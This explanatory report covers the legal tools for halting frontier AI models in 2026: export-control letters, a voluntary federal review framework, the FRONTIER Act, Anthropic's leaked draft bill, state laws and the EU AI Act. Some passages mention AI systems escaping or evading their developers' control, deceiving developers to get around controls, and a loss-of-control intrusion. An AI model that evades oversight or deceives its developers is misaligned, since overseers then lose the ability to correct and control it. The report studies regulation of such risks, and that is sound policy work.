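The voluntary route that Kessler had in mind comes from an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
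2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

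A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The process measures only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is dangerous because it helps design viruses or automates AI research. It also does not limit training or internal deployment. A developer can consult the government about a model still in development, but the 30-day period runs before a release.

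The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority anyway. That restriction applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Lutnick's letter therefore fit the order's wording, though its effect on Anthropic was very close to the licensing that Trump had just ruled out.

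Before the letter, participation looked like a commercial choice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stayed out might have more trouble winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Ten days later, any company considering refusing also had to worry about losing its product overnight.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

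OpenAI faced this choice within two weeks. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making such a process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted it this time as the quickest way to a general release.

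During the preview, Altman held talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. He called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI made many changes along the way. The administration then approved a broad launch, which took place on 9 July after 13 days of restricted release. Officials had shaped the release of a major model without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

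The talks were about who could use the model. Limiting the number of customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed twelve days after the launch.

### The August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, a White House official said on 3 August, but the administration told companies it did not plan to publish it. The next day officials presented it to selected developers. Most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

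- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of these.
- It excludes open-weight models, which is a significant gap because their release is irreversible.
- During the 30-day review, the government must keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge of it.

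Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, rather than early versions. This makes the tests more realistic, since evaluators see roughly what customers will get. But it also means the government doesn't see most internal deployment.

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models. According to Axios, many basic points were still unsettled a month later. Companies had not been allowed to photograph the final document and were working largely from memory. Sources didn't know how to start a review or who would conduct it. One said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making one. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, even though Hugging Face had shown why one might be useful.

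Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, since a published list would help developers train models to pass and might teach attackers something. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model or the review procedure. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

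### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, allocate materials and services for national defence, and demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information in an executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and how it did in safety tests. This requirement only made companies report, so it could not have stopped a model, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

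A president could try to stop training by using the allocation power to direct chips or data centre capacity to other work. Nobody has tested this, and a court might object that Congress passed the act to increase production for national defence, not to prevent it. Parts of the act also expire unless Congress renews them.

Officials can use government procurement to influence what a developer sells. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. Here the government used its buying power to punish a developer for keeping a limit. It could also use that power to reward caution, for example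 by requiring outside safety tests in its contracts, but a company with enough private customers can ignore such terms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

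A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation could make voluntary promises harder to break. If a company advertises safeguards that it doesn't have, or publishes a safety framework and ignores it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers. The commission's settlements in earlier cases about personal data and facial recognition required companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In principle, it could require a company to delete an entire model. But it would first have to investigate and then reach a settlement or win a case, which usually takes many months. It also has less to enforce against a company that makes few promises.

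| Power | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export control letter | Not directly, though it can keep foreign staff away from a model | Yes, and in practice for American users too |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by allocating computing capacity elsewhere | Doubtful |
| Procurement | No | Only for the government and its contractors |
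| Federal Trade Commission | Only through a settlement or court order | Only through a settlement or court order |

Export controls on chips, which a later section covers, can make training harder abroad but do not limit American companies' training at home.

### For and against discretion

Officials can use discretionary power quickly and without a new law. If a model could help attackers break into power grids or banks, waiting for Congress would be reckless. Officials can also act on intelligence they can't publish, and tailor their demands to one model without writing a rule for every model. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

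Even some critics accept part of this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

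Critics mainly complain that nobody can predict or check how officials will use the power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while approving a rival's. It has no evidence that either has happened. But outsiders might never find out, because the framework is unpublished, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation. Some on the right also distrust the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what the Biden administration had done.

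Uncertainty does harm even if officials act in good faith. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't design a model to meet it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* adds that countries have a strong incentive to build their own models or buy from somebody else when they see the US government cut off a model overnight. That would leave more frontier developers outside the reach of American law.

These laws also serve other purposes, which affects what they can do. Export control law governs who receives a technology, so it is poorly suited to a model that is dangerous whoever runs it. If American employees lose control of a model during a test inside the United States, the Commerce Department may have no export to stop. As a result, the government's quickest power is weakest during training and internal deployment, where the most alarming incident of 2026 took place.

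Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay in which law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Such a framework need not slow the government down much. It could still suspend a model the same evening, but would have to give the company its reasons within days and defend them before a judge within two weeks. Under that timetable, Anthropic would have had its hearing before the June controls ended.

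## How American legislation limits frontier models, and how it might

Congress has never passed a law on when the government may stop a frontier model, which is partly why officials used export controls in June 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents. Several federal proposals would let the government suspend a model. Their supporters disagree about whether an official or a judge should order the suspension, and about what should happen to the state laws.

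### What the three state laws require

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported all three state laws. A few years ago, the dangers were too unclear for anyone to write precise rules against them. So Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, which would give legislators better evidence for later rules.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
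| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Large frontier developers |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
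| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

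None of these laws lets a state stop a model. California's attorney general can sue for a fine, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to stop a release the company badly wants.

California's law gives some legal force to the limits that companies set for themselves. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise like OpenAI's to halt development at the Critical level becomes a legal duty while it stands. This makes the promise harder to break quietly, but the company can still weaken or withdraw it fairly easily, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

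California's definition of an incident includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion, which hurt nobody, fell outside that part of the definition. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

State legislators have tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature put a similar ban in its first version of the RAISE Act, then dropped it in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), Newsom has since set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for a study of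 a frontier AI "kill switch". On 7 December, California legislators introduced two AI bills, AB 1 and SB 27. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both but thinks they need more work, especially SB 27.

A state could also ask a court to stop a model under general law, for example as a public nuisance. That would be slow and uncertain in an emergency, and some of the federal proposals would remove even this option.

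### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the oversight rules as a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

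The bill puts developers in three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
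| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed verification organisation assess safety continuously and report at least every six months |

A start-up that has spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier and wouldn't need a safety framework. The bill is stricter than California's law in other ways. For example, it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident, whether or not it hurts anyone.

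The Secretary of Commerce may issue an emergency order to a developer in any tier, suspending or restricting a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control.

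The process would work like this:

1. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a warning.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
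3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary makes the order final, with written reasons, or lets it lapse. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

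A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional claims. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after less than three weeks, so under this bill a court would have had no more chance to review an order that short than it had in June.

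That is a long time for a company to wait for a judge, and a hostile official could ruin a launch without having to defend the decision in court. The bill has some protections against this. The Secretary must give Congress each order within three days, show the developer the information behind it, and lift it once the danger has passed. An official also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

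This power is especially valuable because it covers models that the public can't yet use. If an evaluator had found in July that OpenAI's research model was about to escape and do enormous damage, the Secretary could have stopped the test itself. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

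Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose. But officials might give another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies, and argue that the emergency-order requirement doesn't apply. The courts would have to decide how much of the June approach was still legal.

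The bill's worst flaw is that the Commerce Department may raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but may not lower it as training becomes more efficient. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold, so the Secretary could not suspend them under the bill. Congress could fix this by letting the department lower the threshold too.

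The test for adequate safety is also less precise than it looks. Verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause an epidemic that kills 10 million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the loss from the epidemic would be $100 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the epidemic makes the expected loss $100 billion, so the model fails. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

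King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nevertheless considers the bill the most promising proposal so far. Congress would license organisations whose methods can change with the technology, instead of fixing technical standards in law. That flexibility is valuable because Congress would struggle to update a list of tests every few months. The section on auditors covers the separate problem of how independent the verifiers would be.

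### Anthropic's framework and the leaked draft

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a legislative framework the company published in June 2026. The framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. If a model had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, the government could stop or discourage its release, with fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase for repeat violations.

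Amodei's June essay proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

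On 16 October, Politico published a confidential 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft did not name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson then confirmed that Anthropic had written it and said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

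The draft keeps the 10²⁵ threshold and requires outside evaluations every 180 days, but it makes blocking a model much harder than the June framework suggested. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which leaves out automated AI research, one of the framework's four dangers.

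To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could then order an initial suspension of 45 days. No other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why this barrier is high. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so the government would have to prove its technical case from scratch. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and objects that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

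The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for them later. Hashim does credit the draft with good security rules and some provisions on containment failures and automated AI research, which he considers improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

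Part of the case for involving a court is strong, since doing so would have made June's sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much harder. Judges can also act quickly when they have to. But a court could review an emergency order soon after it takes effect, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the order wait for the court. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about officials using their power against Anthropic than about officials being unable to use it against everyone.

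### One model under both bills

A hypothetical developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff already use the model, and the developer plans to release it in six weeks. An outside evaluator finds that the model can plan and carry out attacks on power grids, and estimates a 5% chance that it will cause an attack that does $20 billion in damage within a year. A 45-day suspension would cost the developer and its customers $600 million.

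| Step | FRONTIER Act | Leaked draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it cover the model? | Yes, because the model took more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, because the model took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who reports the danger? | A licensed verifier, within 72 hours | A registered evaluator, within 72 hours |
| Who can suspend the model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
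| How soon? | The same day, if the Secretary finds that the danger can't wait | After the department has prepared its case and the court has ruled |
| For how long? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 45 days at first |
| When does a judge review it? | After the order becomes final | Before the suspension begins |

The Secretary could probably stop this model. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk that exists now seems to be enough, even if an attack might be months away. The Secretary would have to believe the evaluator, but could act on a preliminary view.

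Under the leaked draft, the developer could argue that a 5% chance of an attack within a year isn't imminent. Its lawyers could also point to the $600 million cost of the suspension, which the court would have to consider. The expected loss from the attack is larger:

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

A sensible judge would consider this figure too, since the department's case is about that danger. But the leaked draft doesn't require this, and the judge might think the evaluator's 5% should be 1%. The expected loss would then be $200 million, and the suspension would look like a mistake. If the evaluator had found the model already attacking a power grid, both bills would probably lead to a suspension, though it would take longer under the leaked draft.

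The result reverses if the developer trained the model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the model, however dangerous it was, while the leaked draft would still let the department go to court. Congress could combine the draft's better threshold with the FRONTIER Act's better emergency power.

### Anthropic's response

After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some other complaints. On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for wording that reflected Anthropic's approach, and his team had gone beyond its task and written a complete document. He had not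 read it himself. He agreed that its language on state laws was too broad, but said Anthropic's position had not changed.

This explanation is plausible, since the draft contradicts what Amodei has written under his own name. It is less reassuring about how the company works, because Anthropic's staff showed Congress a plan that would have restricted the government's ability to act, and its spokesperson defended the plan, before Amodei, the chief executive, had read it. Amodei has promised to join the company's lobbying in the coming months.

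### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation, which go well beyond his June proposal:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
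- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it could help to build later models.
- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model's training and internal deployment, as well as its release, if any of these presents an unacceptable risk to the public. He would require a clear administrative process so that officials can't make secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies assessing their own products.

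Amodei is worried about models that build their successors without people understanding or taking part in the work. He doesn't want to ban using AI to filter data or speed up calculations on chips, which developers have long done. A waiting period removes the need to decide exactly where ordinary assistance ends and dangerous automation begins. It also gives researchers time to study a model before the company depends on it. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

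Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He estimates that it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He thinks a wait of this length would help, but he wants a longer one.

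A rule that covers only "significantly" stronger models would limit developers less. If the wait applied only to models that scored at least five points higher on a capability index than the one before, a developer could make three models, each four points better than the last, without ever having to wait. The third would be 12 points stronger than the starting point. Legislators could prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

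The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a different rule, under which a company would have to make a model public before using it for AI research. This would stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves, but it would also push them to release models sooner. Mowshowitz fears those incentives would be too perverse.

The table compares the main proposals. None of the three state laws appears in it because none lets anyone block a model.

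| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what finding | At what stage | What review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use and deployment | A hearing by the department, then a court with limited grounds to overturn |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | Deployment | Safeguards against misuse of the power |
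| Leaked draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release or use | The court decides everything itself, before any suspension |
| Amodei's November principles | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public | Training, internal deployment and release | A well-defined administrative process |

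### Why preemption divides supporters of regulation

Because federal law can displace state law, Congress has to choose whether its rules will be a floor or a ceiling. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, California could demand a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from going further than federal law in three areas: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, who audits their work on those risks, and how they report incidents. The three state laws mainly cover these areas, so most of their requirements would probably no longer apply. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws on consumer protection or civil rights. State attorneys general who signed up could also help enforce the federal rules.

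The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call, and Trahan faced considerable opposition because of it. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have at least a year from then to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the federal one began. This may be an oversight, and Congress could easily correct it by keeping state rules in force until the federal duties start.

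Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a patchwork of fifty state laws. A developer releases the same model everywhere, and preparing three reports about one incident doesn't make anyone safer. Safety advocates can also offer companies preemption in return for their support, since a federal power to suspend a model would be worth more than several state laws that can't stop one.

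Opponents reply that states have already acted and Congress hasn't, and that existing laws shouldn't be given up for a federal law that may be weak or quickly outdated. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a federal system that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this demand because the Commerce Department could update many of its rules. The leaked draft doesn't meet it, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law.

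Anthropic's position has changed. In June it accepted preemption if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The September draft would have left states little room to regulate catastrophic risk. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow preemption only on the specific matters a federal law already covers.

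Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. This would keep the courts involved whatever Congress did about preemption. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but courts usually impose it only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a very large catastrophe.

### The regulatory capture objection

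Axios reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan an example of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules on their industry to suit themselves. Sacks also warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could raise costs for smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review, 2026) that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

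The objection has some merit because safety work has fixed costs. A $5 million evaluation would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 1% for one with sales of $500 million. The lower compute threshold also covers more companies. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations might cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

Anthropic's framework addresses much of this by exempting developers with little revenue and modest research spending. A company that trained such a model for $14 million and had few customers would have no duties under it. The leaked draft is less clear, because it calls anyone who trains a model above 10²⁵ operations a "frontier developer". The FRONTIER Act exempts smaller companies from audits, but even a small developer must report on its models if it passes 10²⁶ operations. Size exemptions won't satisfy people who worry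 about large open-weight projects. Those projects may have to meet the same standards as closed models, but they can't withdraw a model after release.

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, and replied that the company tries to put caution before profit. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to giving him so much influence over the rules. A better reply to Sacks is that the rules would also limit Anthropic, since a waiting period or a blocked release would hurt the leading company more than a start-up with no frontier model.

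Sacks fears that Anthropic wants heavy rules that will burden its competitors. The leaked draft supports a different version of the objection, since Hashim and Calvin found that it would protect Anthropic from the government. That is the more familiar kind of capture, and it is easier to check because critics can point to the clauses. Congress can still use a company's technical knowledge, but it would be wise to have someone else write the final wording.

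### Where the bills stand

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| AB 1 and SB 27 (California) | Introduced on 7 December |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in the House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's June framework | A published proposal, not a bill |
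| Anthropic's leaked draft | No sponsor or bill number; Anthropic has promised to revise the preemption wording |
| Amodei's five principles | An outline without legislative text |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill seems very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

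Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. They may want stronger safety rules and less preemption than the FRONTIER Act offers, though the bill's support from both parties could still help it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. In September he promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. He might be more willing to sign a bill that overrides state laws, but that provision is also the one most likely to lose Democratic votes.

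## How the European Union and other regional bodies can restrict a model

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates many uses of AI, and one chapter covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about such a model, test it, order it off the European market and fine its provider. The Commission does this through its AI Office. A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based.

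### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the law's preamble, the total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work out of pretraining. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its training data and number of users.

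This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. It will still become outdated as training gets more efficient, but unlike the Commerce Department under that bill, the Commission can lower it if neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments object.

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the provider learns that it will. A company planning a 60-day training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would pass the threshold on about day 20, but it knows the planned total before it starts. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it should therefore notify the Commission around the start of training.

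When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that trained a model inefficiently and got mediocre results would have a decent case. It would be harder to argue that a very capable model is harmless because the company filters its answers. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class. If the Commission designated the model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

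The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out four further duties in Article 55. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

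Articles 53 and 54 add duties for providers of general-purpose models more widely, such as keeping technical documentation. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### From an alert to a fine

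The Commission's powers become more severe in roughly this order:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) puts the panel at 60 independent experts. A simple majority can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office can also act without one.
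2. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance, and it sets a deadline.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
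4. **Request for measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to meet its documentation duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, it can also tell the provider to reduce a systemic risk.
5. **Restriction or withdrawal (Article 93).** The Commission can require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
6. **Fine (Article 101).** A provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure can owe up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

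Before an evaluation or a measure, the Office can hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

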